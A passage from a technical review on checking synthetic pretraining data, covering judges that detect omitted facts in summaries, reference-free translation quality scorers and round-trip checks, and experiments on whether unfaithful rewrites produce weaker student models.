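| Judge checks support and completeness, scores out of 10, average of eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Several calls: list the facts, grade them, check each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One call with reasoning: list the facts, then check each | 36.9% | 6.2% |

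Telling the judge to check completeness made it flag more of everything, including complete notes. The two methods that list facts did much better, but even the best one missed almost two thirds of the omissions. Both did worst when the note still contained evidence of the missing fact, such as a diagnosis that relies on an omitted finding. Fox and colleagues set the flagging thresholds for these two methods after seeing results, and the thresholds did not transfer to notes from commercial tools. Ordinary judges may have done poorly partly because the model had no room to reason. A Gemini-family judge with some room to reason caught 19–21% of omissions without a list, with false alarms below 4%.

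A long list of facts can also make a judge useless. One method checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not cover them all, including 98.7% of the complete notes. Concise notes and good summaries leave out trivial facts, so requiring 100% recall would reject nearly everything.

Dejl and colleagues found that a single prompt was the most accurate method in their hand-checked sample, with 88% of its outputs fully correct. This seems to contradict the earlier findings, but the prompt asked the model to list the covered and missing facts, much like the successful single call in the medical study. Their texts also came with a question that narrowed down which facts mattered. On a dataset with longer texts, the single prompt sometimes failed to match a source fact with the same fact in different words, and question answering did better with three of the five models.

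Developers can also train a dedicated detector. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 90,000 examples to recognise 11 kinds of error, with separate labels for omissions, contradictions and baseless information. The model distinguished flawed outputs from sound ones with 89.1% accuracy on the team's own test set. However, GPT-4o had inserted the errors in both the training and test data, and natural errors may be harder to detect. The categories suit rewriting because the detector treats a missing detail as an error only when the task requires a complete account, as paraphrasing does.

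### Changing the source to test one fact

Karkehabadi and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't search the output for the fact at all. They change one fact in the source and measure how much less probable the output becomes under a language model. If the drug summary depends on the figure 212, then changing it to 340 in the source should make the summary much less likely. Changing "six months" to "two years" should have little effect, because the summary never mentions the period. With $\ell(x' \mid x)$ for the average log-probability per token of output $x'$ given source $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ for the altered source, the measure is

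$$\Delta = \ell(x' \mid x) - \ell(x' \mid \tilde{x})$$

A small $\Delta$ points to an omission. Averaged over up to three different changes to each fact, the test reached an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825 across four models, compared with 0.640 for the entailment classifier. However, rewording the fact without changing its meaning also lowered the output's probability. Subtracting this effect from the single-change version of the test reduced its AUROC to between 0.591 and 0.624. The test also needs someone to specify which fact to check, so it could replace the evaluator in the key-point method but not the extractor.

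### Checking a billion documents

The more accurate methods all use a capable language model to read the source and the output, which takes a lot of computing at the scale of pretraining. Yu and Xiong's figures for rewriting allow a rough estimate. Their one-billion-parameter generator took 698 hours on an H100 GPU to process 72 billion tokens, while the 70-billion-parameter model behind ReWire took 63,360. For a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, that is about 9,700 and 880,000 hours. A 70-billion-parameter judge that listed and checked every key point could therefore need tens of times as much computing as rewriting with the small generator. It would probably need less than ReWire if its answers were short, because ReWire's model writes a long plan before each rewrite. A smaller judge needs less computing but makes more mistakes, as the error rates for Llama 3.1 8B show.

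Developers can instead check a random sample. If a judge flags 5% of 30,000 sampled documents, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.25 percentage points, whether the corpus has a million documents or ten billion. That is precise enough to compare two prompts or generators, or to notice when a pipeline starts dropping more content.

A larger sample does nothing about the judge's own mistakes. Suppose 10% of documents have a serious omission, and the judge performs like the multi-call method in the medical study, catching 24.6% of omissions and wrongly flagging 2.7% of complete texts. It will flag

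$$0.10 \times 0.246 + 0.90 \times 0.027 = 0.049$$

or 4.9% of the documents, and about half of those flags will be false. A developer who knows both error rates can work backwards to the true figure of 10%. But if the judge wrongly flags 4% of complete web pages instead of 2.7%, the same calculation gives 15%. The error rates therefore have to come from hand-checked documents of the same kind as the corpus.

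People make mistakes in these checks too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy, most often a missing fact. They also cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages found only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The doctors caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

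A random sample can miss rare failures entirely. If a perfect judge finds no fabricated quotations in 30,000 randomly chosen documents, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 100,000 affected documents in a billion. A random sample also contains few examples of rare kinds of source. If one page in 10,000 reports a clinical trial, a sample of 30,000 pages contains about three of them, too few to show whether the generator handles trial results well. A developer who cares about such pages has to sample them separately.

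## How can translation errors be detected without a human translation to compare with?

Quality estimation scores a machine translation using only the source text and the translation itself. Traditional overlap scores such as chrF instead compare the translation with a reference, which is a professional's translation of the same text. Developers who translate web pages into training data rarely have references, since a page with a good human translation wouldn't need a machine one. They need quality estimation to choose a translation model, discard bad translations and estimate how many errors remain in a finished dataset.

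The checks used for summaries and rewrites partly work for translations too. A model that reads both languages can list the key points of an English page and look for each one in the Maltese version. But the model has to read Maltese well, and a key-point check doesn't cover grammar, tone or unnatural wording, which the student model also learns from.

### Turning errors into a score

Most quality-estimation methods try to predict how a human annotator would rate a translation. Under MQM, the framework of error categories and severities, a major error usually costs five points and a minor error one. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, used this rule for part of a competition between scoring methods at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. To compare texts of different lengths, an evaluator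 can divide by the number of words. With $M$ major and $m$ minor errors in $W$ words,

$$\text{penalty per 100 words} = 100 \times \frac{5M + m}{W}$$

Suppose a 200-word translation of a medical leaflet has one major error and three minor ones. The penalty is $5 + 3 = 8$ points, or 4 per 100 words. Another translation of the same length with eight minor errors also gets 4. Those errors might all be misplaced commas, while the major error in the first translation might change "do not take more than four tablets a day" to "take more than four tablets a day".

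A serious error counts for even less in a long text. If that instruction is the only mistake in a 1,000-word leaflet, the penalty is 0.5 per 100 words, half the penalty for a 200-word leaflet with two misplaced commas. Developers who care about factual accuracy should therefore count major errors separately.

For most language pairs, Lavie and colleagues used a simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation. Annotators mark the faulty words and their severity without naming a category, then rate the whole translation on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider lets them give a very low score to a text with one disastrous error, but it leaves more to personal judgement. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's translation team reports that ten professional annotators rated the same 651 translations between English and Chinese from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of their ratings for each translation averaged 15.6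 points, so even an ideal scorer would often disagree with any one annotator.

### Scorers trained on human ratings

CometKiwi is an encoder, a network that turns text into lists of numbers. It takes in the source and the translation, and its final layer converts the result into a quality score. Its developers trained it on translations that people had rated for WMT between 2017 and 2019 and on another collection of rated translations. Because it generates no text, it needs far less computing than a large language model that writes out a list of errors.

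Google's MetricX-25 works in a similar way but starts from a much larger model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) pairs it with a second system that marks individual errors. Lavie and colleagues report that MetricX-25 was trained first on overall ratings, normalised to make them comparable, and then on a mixture of overall ratings and MQM scores. Each training example was labelled with its score type so that the model could learn to produce either.

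Much of these scorers' agreement with people can come from how well a translation reads, rather than from detecting mistranslations. Lavie and colleagues included a control, Sentinel-cand, which receives only the translation, so it can penalise clumsy writing but cannot check the meaning. It still agreed with the annotators better than CometKiwi did, both in ranking translation systems and in ranking different translations of the same passage. For translations of the same passage, the reference-free version of MetricX-25 agreed with annotators on 52.4% of pairs and the control on 49.4%.

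Fluent mistranslations can score well for the same reason. Other teams built test sets to expose weaknesses in the scorers, and Lavie and colleagues report that fluent text could score well even if it was irrelevant to the source. Fluent translations with errors are also common. Tencent's team had a language-model judge check 5,000 translations by its previous model, and the judge found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of them and an omission or addition in 21.2%.

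### Language models that mark errors

A general-purpose language model can mark individual errors, as an MQM annotator does. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, tested this on Chinese sentences with English translations. In their first prompt, they asked the model for up to five errors, each with its type, the faulty words and a severity of major or minor. They then gave major errors a weight of 5 and minor errors a weight of 1, and compared the results with expert annotations.

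All three models in the comparison were stricter than the experts. GPT-4o marked 3.29 errors per segment (a sentence or short passage), while the experts marked 1.59. GPT-4o rated about 40% of the errors it marked as major, compared with about 21% for the experts. Few of the extra marks were hallucinations, and many were defensible. For example, one Chinese sentence means that a battery is in use, and GPT-4o marked the translation "The battery is working" as a major error. The wording is slightly off, but many readers would accept it. A developer who discarded every translation with a marked error would lose a lot of usable text.

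The researchers then asked GPT-4o to rate severity from 1 to 5 and ignored everything below 3. With this change and a more detailed prompt, the number of errors counted fell to 1.39 per segment. But the correlation between the model's scores and the experts' rose only from 0.485 to 0.504, and the model often marked different words from the experts. Its F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.347. GPT-4o identified no omissions until the prompt included an example of one, which is consistent with the trouble judges have with content missing from summaries.

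Newer models do better, and they aren't always stricter than people. When Thellmann and colleagues compared models with professional translators on test questions in nine languages, GPT-5.2 found 44% of the errors the translators marked, with an F1 of 0.55. These figures imply that roughly seven in ten of its marks matched a translator's, and that it marked fewer errors than the translators did. Its F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages, though the samples were small. xCOMET-XXL, a trained scorer that also marks errors, found 32% of the translators' errors, but only about a quarter of its marks matched theirs. GPT-4o mini and LLaMA-4 each found less than a tenth of the translators' errors.

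Combining several models does not always improve error detection. In *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which concerns translations involving Arabic dialects, a team extended its error marks to cover words that at least two other systems had marked, and the score fell slightly, from 0.498 to 0.495. Agreement between models can help to decide which marks to trust, but it can't reveal an error that none of them marked.

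Cost also limits the use of language models as judges. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) designed a judge to be as cheap as possible. It uses GPT-5.4 without reasoning, outputs only a score for each segment and handles up to 20 segments per call. Scoring the 2026 WMT test data still took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. The MultiSynt/MT corpus has about 60,000 times as many tokens, not counting the English source text that a judge would also have to process.

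One way to reduce the cost is to have a large model annotate a sample and then train a small scorer on the annotations. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran did this with about 31,000 segments annotated by GPT-4o. For Chinese to English, the small scorer's correlation with expert scores was 0.513, compared with 0.470 for a scorer trained on human annotations. For English to German, it was 0.447, compared with 0.503. They trained each scorer only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

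Both Chinese–English scorers matched expert scores much better on poor translations than on good ones. Among translations that experts scored below 0.8 out of 1, the correlations were 0.523 for the scorer trained on GPT-4o's annotations and 0.434 for the other. Among those above 0.9, which made up more than half the test, the correlations were −0.157 and 0.019. Correlations usually shrink when scores are close together, but these figures still suggest that small scorers are more useful for removing the worst translations than for picking the best.

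### Translating the text back

A developer can also run a round trip, translating the output back into the source language, and compare the result with the original. With $x'$ for the translation and $\hat{x}$ for the version translated back, the steps are

$$x \rightarrow x' \rightarrow \hat{x}, \quad \text{then compare } \hat{x} \text{ with } x$$

The two texts being compared are in the same language, usually English, so the developer can use any of the checks for rewrites. NVIDIA filtered its safety data this way with a similarity score, which can easily miss a lost "not". Checking key points would be more reliable but slower.

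The check can raise false alarms, because the second translation may introduce errors of its own. Suppose each direction independently produces a serious error in 5% of passages, and every error shows up in the comparison. Then 9.75% of passages fail the check, and in nearly half of them the first translation is sound.

Round-trip translation can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose "a light jacket" means a thin jacket, but a model translates it into German as *eine helle Jacke*, which means a pale jacket. The translation back into English may well be "a light jacket" again, and comparing the two English versions then reveals no problem. French *tu* and *vous* both come back as "you", so the check can't detect the wrong level of formality either. Errors are more likely to cancel when the same model translates in both directions, because it may link the same wrong pair of words each time.

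Checking a translation by translating it back is also less reliable for smaller languages, because models translate out of them better than into them. A model may turn ungrammatical Maltese back into good English, and the student model would still train on the ungrammatical Maltese.

Round-trip translation also favours literal wording. If a model translates "it's raining cats and dogs" into German word for word, translating the German back into English will probably restore the idiom exactly. A natural German version such as *es regnet in Strömen* might come back as "it's pouring", which is less similar to the original even though the German is a better translation.

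### Asking questions about the translated passage

*Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) introduces TREQA, which tests whether a reader could learn the same things from a translation as from its source. The method applies the question-based check for rewrites across two languages.

1. A language model reads the source passage and writes questions in English about its important phrases, concepts and entities.
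2. A model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the translation.
3. A separate trained scorer rates how closely each pair of answers agrees, from 1 to 5.

The quality score is the average over all the questions. With $Q$ for the set of questions, $A(x, q)$ for the answer to question $q$ from text $x$, and $\rho$ for the agreement between two answers,

$$\text{score}(x') = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \rho\big(A(x', q),\, A(x, q)\big)$$

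Both answers come from the same model because the model that writes the questions sometimes takes its own answers from the translation instead of the source.

The result depends on the questions. For the medical leaflet, "What number of tablets does the leaflet mention?" has the answer "four" in both texts, so the lost "not" doesn't affect the score. "May a patient take five tablets in a day?" has the answer "no" in the source and "yes" in the translation. TREQA's prompt asks for answers that are key phrases, concepts or entities, which makes the first type of question more likely. Fernandes and colleagues also tried showing the question writer several competing translations so that it could ask about their differences. Without a reference translation, this raised accuracy from 43.9% to 56.7% with GPT-4o but lowered it from 57.8% to 46.7% with Qwen2.5 72B.

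Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the method prefers the same translation as an expert, so guessing gives 50%. On 180 judgements of paragraphs of literature translated into English, TREQA scored 57.8% at best and xCOMET scored 55.6%, a difference of only four judgements. On a second set of literary translations, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better by simply marking MQM errors than any version of TREQA did. For German, for example, it scored 62.0% against TREQA's 52.0%.

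Small differences in how the hardware carries out calculations can change TREQA's questions from one run to the next, and the order of the translations can bias the answers. Fernandes and colleagues tested TREQA only on translations into English, whereas most corpora of translated training data were translated from English.

### The latest competition results

The 2026 WMT competition covered 21 language pairs, from English–German to English–Northern Sámi, with long segments of several sentences. Tencent's report reproduces results for the eight pairs the organisers prioritised, and the table shows some of these. The first measure is the correlation between the scorer's and human annotators' judgements of how much better one translation of a passage is than another. The second is how well they agree on which of two translation systems is better. For both, 1 is perfect agreement.

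| Scorer | Needs a reference | Same passage | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

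Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first among the official entries without using a reference. In 2025, by contrast, general-purpose models ranked whole systems well but did worse than chrF on translations of the same passage. The choice of model still matters a great deal, since Llama 3.3 70B scored below chrF. The instructions seem to matter less. Tencent's judge, which runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash and checks translations against a detailed list of error types, averaged 0.832.

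CometKiwi came last of the scorers in Tencent's table, but it dates from 2022, and the table omits newer trained scorers such as MetricX-25. Smaller models may also be good enough for many pipelines. The WMT26 organisers' findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked translation systems better than older neural scorers did. The open models also listed errors and suggested corrections.

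A filter has to compare translations of different pages and decide which are good enough, and neither measure in the table tests quite that. WMT (2026) added a task closer to this, in which a system labels each segment as error-free or not. The organisers intended it to identify translations that people can publish without checking, and filtering training data would need a similar decision.

### Long documents, literal wording and smaller languages

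A scorer that reads one sentence at a time can't detect errors that depend on other sentences, such as the wrong German pronoun for the Dardanelles campaign or a town given different names in different paragraphs. Fernandes and colleagues point out that developers train most scorers on ratings of single sentences, because ratings of whole documents are expensive to collect.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, tried a separate check for inconsistent translation across a document. GPT-4.1 mini first looked for errors of meaning and language in each segment, then read the whole translated document and looked only for names, terms and fixed expressions that changed partway through. This second step altered 10.1% of the scores but hardly affected the ranking of translation systems. Inconsistencies are rarer than errors within a segment,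 and the model also had trouble keeping track of names over a long text.

Another 2025 entry, SEGALE-QE, splits a long translation into sentences and matches them with the source. It gives any sentence without a counterpart the worst possible score, 25, and then averages the scores. This should catch a sentence that the generator dropped, but one missing sentence among 50 perfect ones raises the average by only about half a point, so a developer would do better to count missing sentences separately.

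A judge may fail to penalise literal wording, or even score it above natural wording. In Kim and colleagues' results, human corrections of machine translations had an average rank of 1.3 among all the systems, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that the corrected translations may be more polished, or that the judge may score text higher when it stays close to the structure of the source, but they could not tell which was right without human ratings.

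The second set of literary translations in Fernandes and colleagues' study, which pairs Google Translate versions with human ones, gives some support to the second explanation. COMET-QE, a trained scorer from the same family as CometKiwi, agreed with the experts on only 33.3% of the pairs translated from French. Guessing would have given 50%, so COMET-QE tended to give the higher score to the version the experts rejected. The experts probably chose the human translation in most pairs, which would mean that the machine's wording tended to score higher. Developers who want natural text therefore need a separate check, such as perplexity or a native speaker's opinion.

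Scorers are also less reliable for languages with little data, where Lavie and colleagues report poor agreement with human ratings. The lack of data also makes scorers difficult to test. Garland and Berger had no rated translations into Northern Sámi and couldn't read the language, so they tested on 2,000 segments, half of which they had damaged by adding and removing random words, inserting source text and changing punctuation. They acknowledge that this is nowhere near a real test, since actual mistranslations are much harder to notice.

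A scorer that works in every language may not use the same scale in each. A score of 0.8 might mean a good translation in Spanish and a mediocre one in Icelandic, so a developer who applies one cut-off to 36 languages could keep bad translations in some and throw away good ones in others. *XQ-MEval* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting scores so that their distributions line up across languages.

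## Do summaries and rewrites that lose information produce worse models?

Checking rewrites for lost or altered content takes a lot of computing, which is worthwhile only if training on faithful text produces better models. The evidence is mixed. Yu and Xiong trained generators with and without rewards for fidelity, and text from the generator trained with those rewards produced the better model. Niklaus and colleagues compared prompts and generators, and their best models were trained on text from the generator that made the most arithmetic mistakes.

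### Rewards for meaning, structure and length

Yu and Xiong's method, RePro, trains the generator by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the generator's output and training makes high-scoring output more likely. The generator writes eight versions of each source document. The program gives version $i$ a reward $r_i$ and compares it with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

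Training raises the probability of versions with a positive $A_i$, lowers that of the others, and limits how far the generator can move from its starting point. The reward has four parts:

$$r = 3\,[q(x') - q(x)] + f_{\text{meaning}} + f_{\text{structure}} + f_{\text{length}}$$

Here $q$ is a quality rating out of 5 from DataMan, a small model that grades text on criteria such as coherence and topic focus. Each $f$ is 1 if the rewrite passes a test of fidelity and 0 if it fails:

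- **Meaning:** the rewrite reaches the BERTScore threshold of 0.65.
- **Structure:** a four-billion-parameter judge model finds that the rewrite keeps the layout, so that a list stays a list.
- **Length:** the rewrite is no more than 1.25 times as long as the source.

A rewrite earns 3 points if it raises the quality rating by one point but fails all three tests, or if it passes all three but leaves the rating unchanged. To earn more, the generator has to both improve the text and stay close to it.

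None of the rewards checks facts. The length test has no lower limit, so a generator could drop half a page and still pass it. The key-point check is useful as independent evidence because the training never rewarded it. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of key points and had up to 92% fewer omissions than those of WRAP and ReWire. The easiest way to satisfy all four rewards is probably to keep most of the page and tidy the prose. Yu and Xiong did not try training without the quality reward, because they expected the generator would then copy its source.

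They then trained students with 400 million parameters, using the best original pages for half of the text and varying the other half. They scored the students on 22 tasks by centred accuracy, which adjusts for guessing. If a student's accuracy is $a$ and guessing would give $g$, the score is $(a-g)/(1-g)$, so a student that gets 40% on four-option questions scores 0.2.

| Other half of the training text | Commonsense (3 tasks) | Language (6) | Reading (3) | Symbolic problems (5) | World knowledge (5) | All 22 |
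|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-best original pages | 0.270 | 0.258 | 0.056 | 0.150 | 0.177 | 0.189 |
| Rewrites, prompting only | 0.243 | 0.268 | 0.051 | 0.174 | 0.202 | 0.198 |
| Rewrites, quality reward only | 0.224 | 0.256 | 0.068 | 0.170 | 0.204 | 0.195 |
| Rewrites, all four rewards | 0.285 | 0.278 | 0.072 | 0.194 | 0.212 | 0.217 |
| Questions and answers from a 30-billion-parameter generator | 0.241 | 0.265 | 0.112 | 0.157 | 0.230 | 0.208 |

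Removing the fidelity rewards lowered the student's score by 0.022, which was most of its gain over training on original text. Training the generator for quality alone gave slightly worse results than not training it. Describing the rewards in the prompt, instead of training on them, raised the score only from 0.198 to 0.199.

Larger students also gained from RePro, though by less. The score rose from 0.286 to 0.299 with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 0.354 to 0.367 with 2.8 billion. When Yu and Xiong instead gave a 1.4-billion-parameter student four times as much training on original text, to match the computing that RePro spends on rewriting, it scored only 0.279.

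### What the comparison isolates

Yu and Xiong removed all three fidelity rewards at once, so their result shows that the rewards helped as a group, but not that preserving information was the reason. They also trained generators that each lacked one reward. Without the length reward, the output was much longer. Without the structure reward, the generator overused Markdown formatting, and without the meaning reward, the average BERTScore fell from 0.75 to 0.56. They report no student results for these generators, so the harm from removing all three rewards could have come from altered meaning, uniform layout or padding.

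The problem may also have been what the generator added more than what it left out. On the Gallipoli page, the generator trained for quality alone kept all five facts but added paragraphs of its own around them. This is one page, and Yu and Xiong report key-point figures only for RePro, WRAP and ReWire, so we don't know how much this generator usually left out.

The task scores don't suggest that lost facts caused the gap between the two generators either. Three commonsense tasks account for 38% of the gap, while the eight tasks on reading and world knowledge, where missing facts should do the most harm, account for about 10%. Some of the harm may be hidden, because a generator that invents paragraphs also adds true facts.

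The overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Yu and Xiong drew the original pages three times with different random seeds, and the average score varied by only about 0.00025. However, they did not repeat the rewriting, and scores for single categories are less stable. Student models trained on text from their two RePro generators had almost identical average scores, but their reading scores were 0.103 and 0.072.

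A quality reward can increase fidelity. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, training for quality alone raised the share of reformatted pages that were faithful by 20 percentage points, to 55.0%, though a fidelity reward raised it much further.

### Students trained on summaries

Niklaus and colleagues trained student models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, half original text and half rewritten text. They kept the original half fixed and changed how they rewrote the other half. Both the original text and the documents they rewrote came from FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational. They used the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 for the rewriting. The scores are averages over 12 tests, on a scale of 0 to 100.

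| Rewritten half of the training text | Ban on additions in the prompt | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | No | 15.31 |
| Tables | No | 14.83 |
| Diverse QA Pairs | No | 14.58 |
| FAQ | No | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | No | 14.30 |
| Continue (new text in the same style) | No | 13.73 |
| ReWire's prompt | No | 13.72 |
| Distill | Yes | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia | No | 13.14 |
| Knowledge List | In effect | 13.11 |
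| Summarize | No | 13.01 |
| Extract Knowledge | Yes | 11.81 |

Replacing half of FineWeb-HQ with plain summaries of similar pages improved the student, which scored 11.82 when trained on FineWeb-HQ alone. Plain summaries still did worse than DCLM, a filtered web dataset that scored 13.77 with no rewriting, but DCLM is a different collection and better suited to these tests than the pages that Niklaus and colleagues summarised.

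Repetition may also have put summaries at a disadvantage. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens for each prompt, and repeated the output if it fell short of the token budget. Summaries are short, so the student probably read many of them more than once. Summaries from a 12-billion-parameter generator produced an even worse student, which scored 11.54, slightly below a student trained on FineWeb-HQ alone. The larger generator may have written shorter summaries, which would omit more and be repeated more often, but Niklaus and colleagues don't report their length.

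*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* reports a similar result. DatologyAI trained one-billion-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus another 10 billion that differed between runs. Repeating the same web text gave an average accuracy of 45.5% on 14 tests, and adding summaries of it gave 46.7%. Adding 10 billion tokens of new web text gave 46.2%, so summaries helped at least as much as new text. Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and stories that a much larger generator wrote from scratch, gave a slightly higher 47.1%. DatologyAI's own mixture of rewriting styles reached 50.4%, but the company sells data curation and has not released that text.

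Neither experiment measured how much the summaries left out, but short summaries are bound to omit a lot. These results therefore count against the idea that losing information always harms the student.

### Mistakes, variety and the choice of generator

Niklaus and colleagues also compared six generators with one to two billion parameters each. The table gives the average student score over four formats (maths, FAQ, tables and tutorials), along with three measurements of 10,000 maths outputs from each generator.

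| Generator | Correct equations | Outputs without a digit | Distinct openings | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 57.3% | 23.0% | 1,897 | 16.55 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.1% | 2.1% | 476 | 15.54 |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.8% | 1.9% | 1,627 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 71.6% | 0.7% | 1,041 | 14.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 68.1% | 7.7% | 1,857 | 14.72 |
| Qwen 3 | 78.9% | 0.1% | 40 | 14.49 |

The best student was trained on outputs from SmolLM2, which made the most arithmetic errors, and the worst on outputs from Qwen 3, which was the most accurate. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to how varied the outputs were. Of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs, 7,619 began with the same ten characters. They argue that a student learns little from such repetition after a while. Across a wider set of outputs, more uniform formatting went with lower student scores, but the correlation was weak, at −0.29.

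Variety explains the results for SmolLM2 and Qwen 3 better than it explains those for the generators in between. Gemma 3 produced the second-worst student despite having almost as many distinct openings as SmolLM2, while Falcon 3 produced the second-best with far fewer. Niklaus and colleagues point out that SmolLM2's training on rewriting tasks may also have contributed to its result.

Correct arithmetic is also different from fidelity, since a generator can copy every number from the page and then add them up wrongly. Niklaus and colleagues did not count the key points that survived, so their comparison gives little evidence about whether faithful rewrites produce better models.

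Arithmetic errors in the training data do seem to matter for GSM8K, a test made up of school maths problems. When Niklaus and colleagues used larger versions of Gemma 3 to write maths problems for training, GSM8K scores rose steadily, although the average over all 12 tests did not.

| Size of the Gemma 3 generator | All 12 tests | GSM8K | SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 10.60 | 44.42 |
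| 1 billion | 15.31 | 12.36 | 53.81 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 13.51 | 46.03 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 13.96 | 43.39 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 14.30 | 42.08 |

DCLM scored 10.87 on GSM8K, so maths problems from the smallest generator did not help. Larger generators probably make fewer mistakes, though the count of correct equations covers only the six smaller generators. The larger ones may also write better problems.

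Niklaus and colleagues conclude that generators with more than one billion parameters bring no benefit for most prompts. For maths problems, that conclusion depends on one reading test, SQuAD v2. The model trained on the 27-billion-parameter generator's output scored almost 12 points lower on that test than the model trained on the one-billion-parameter generator's output, but slightly higher on the other 11 tests combined.

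### Tests that resemble the rewrites

A question in SQuAD v2 comes with a passage, and the answer, if there is one, is a phrase in that passage. A student can do well without remembering any facts from its training, so the test doesn't measure whether rewriting lost facts. Students that have read many passages followed by questions and answers have an advantage. SQuAD v2 accounts for a little over half of SmolLM2's lead over Qwen 3.

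Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge the problem and separate the general quality of training data from its resemblance to the test format. One of their results suggests that resemblance matters a good deal. They varied the share of SmolLM2's rewrites in the training text from 10% to 90%. The score was 11.8 with no rewrites, 15.1 with 10%, and 16.8 at its best, with 60% and 80%. The first 10% therefore brought about two thirds of the largest gain. A student could plausibly learn a format from those 2 billion tokens, but is less likely to have learned most of the useful facts from them.

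*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ReWire with the question-and-answer text in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. A three-billion-parameter student trained on original text scored 25.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, which is about chance. NVIDIA's text raised this to 38.0%, but the average over 22 tasks barely moved, from 0.362 to 0.363. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the question format explains much of the difference on MMLU.

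Rewriting looks less useful when models are tested on predicting text instead of answering questions. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and measured their loss, or how poorly they predicted unseen text, on ordinary English from 14 domains and from Wikipedia. Students trained only on rewritten web pages did no better than students trained on the raw pages, even though the generator had turned messy text into clean prose or into questions and answers.

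Format can't be the whole explanation, because RePro's rewrites keep the layout of the source and still improved the average score. They also did better overall than question-and-answer text from a generator more than seven times as large, although that text did better on reading and world knowledge and worse only on the other three categories.

### Facts from the generator

A student model can also gain from unfaithful rewrites when the generator adds useful information. ReWire's 70-billion-parameter generator was trained on far more text than any single page contains, and its prompt encourages it to expand on the source. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the source page is spam, made up of meaningless sentences stuffed with search phrases about inserting Excel sheets into OneNote, so a faithful rewrite would have been worthless. The actual rewrite is a clear guide with three numbered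 methods, and the generator supplied almost all of its content.

Nguyen and colleagues found that adding ReWire's text to original text raised a seven-billion-parameter student's accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test, from 32.6% to 44.7%, whereas starting from twice as many web pages raised it only to 35.6%. The student's accuracy also rose from 23.4% to 26.6% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their method could put more invented claims into the training text, but these results suggest that the true additions outweighed the false ones, at least for common knowledge.

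Yu and Xiong's comparison is less favourable to ReWire. ReWire beat both versions of RePro on world knowledge only with 1.4-billion-parameter students, by 0.312 to 0.303 and 0.298. With 400-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter students, one version of RePro scored higher. ReWire's average over all 22 tasks was lower than RePro's at every size. Yu and Xiong also tried training their generator on 50,000 rewrites by GPT-4o before reinforcement learning. The student's world knowledge score rose from 0.212 to 0.216, but its overall score fell from 0.217 to 0.208. They suspect that the GPT-4o examples taught the generator to add facts, which helped with world knowledge but hurt performance on other tasks.

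A generator that adds material may also add test questions. Niklaus and colleagues searched datasets for documents that share a run of ten words with a test item. ReWire's text contained about 1,900 such documents per billion tokens, against 365 in DCLM, which draws on the same web crawl. Most matches were with two commonsense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, which may have been in the 70-billion-parameter model's own training data. The overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since a student trained on ReWire's text scored lower on HellaSwag than one trained on DCLM, and about the same on PIQA.

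DatologyAI notes the same difficulty in its own experiments. A generator that continues or summarises a page has learned from far more than the 20 billion tokens in the comparison, so some of the student's gain may come from outside the dataset. When the generator adds knowledge, the student's score can't measure how much of the source a rewrite preserved.

### What original text adds to the mix

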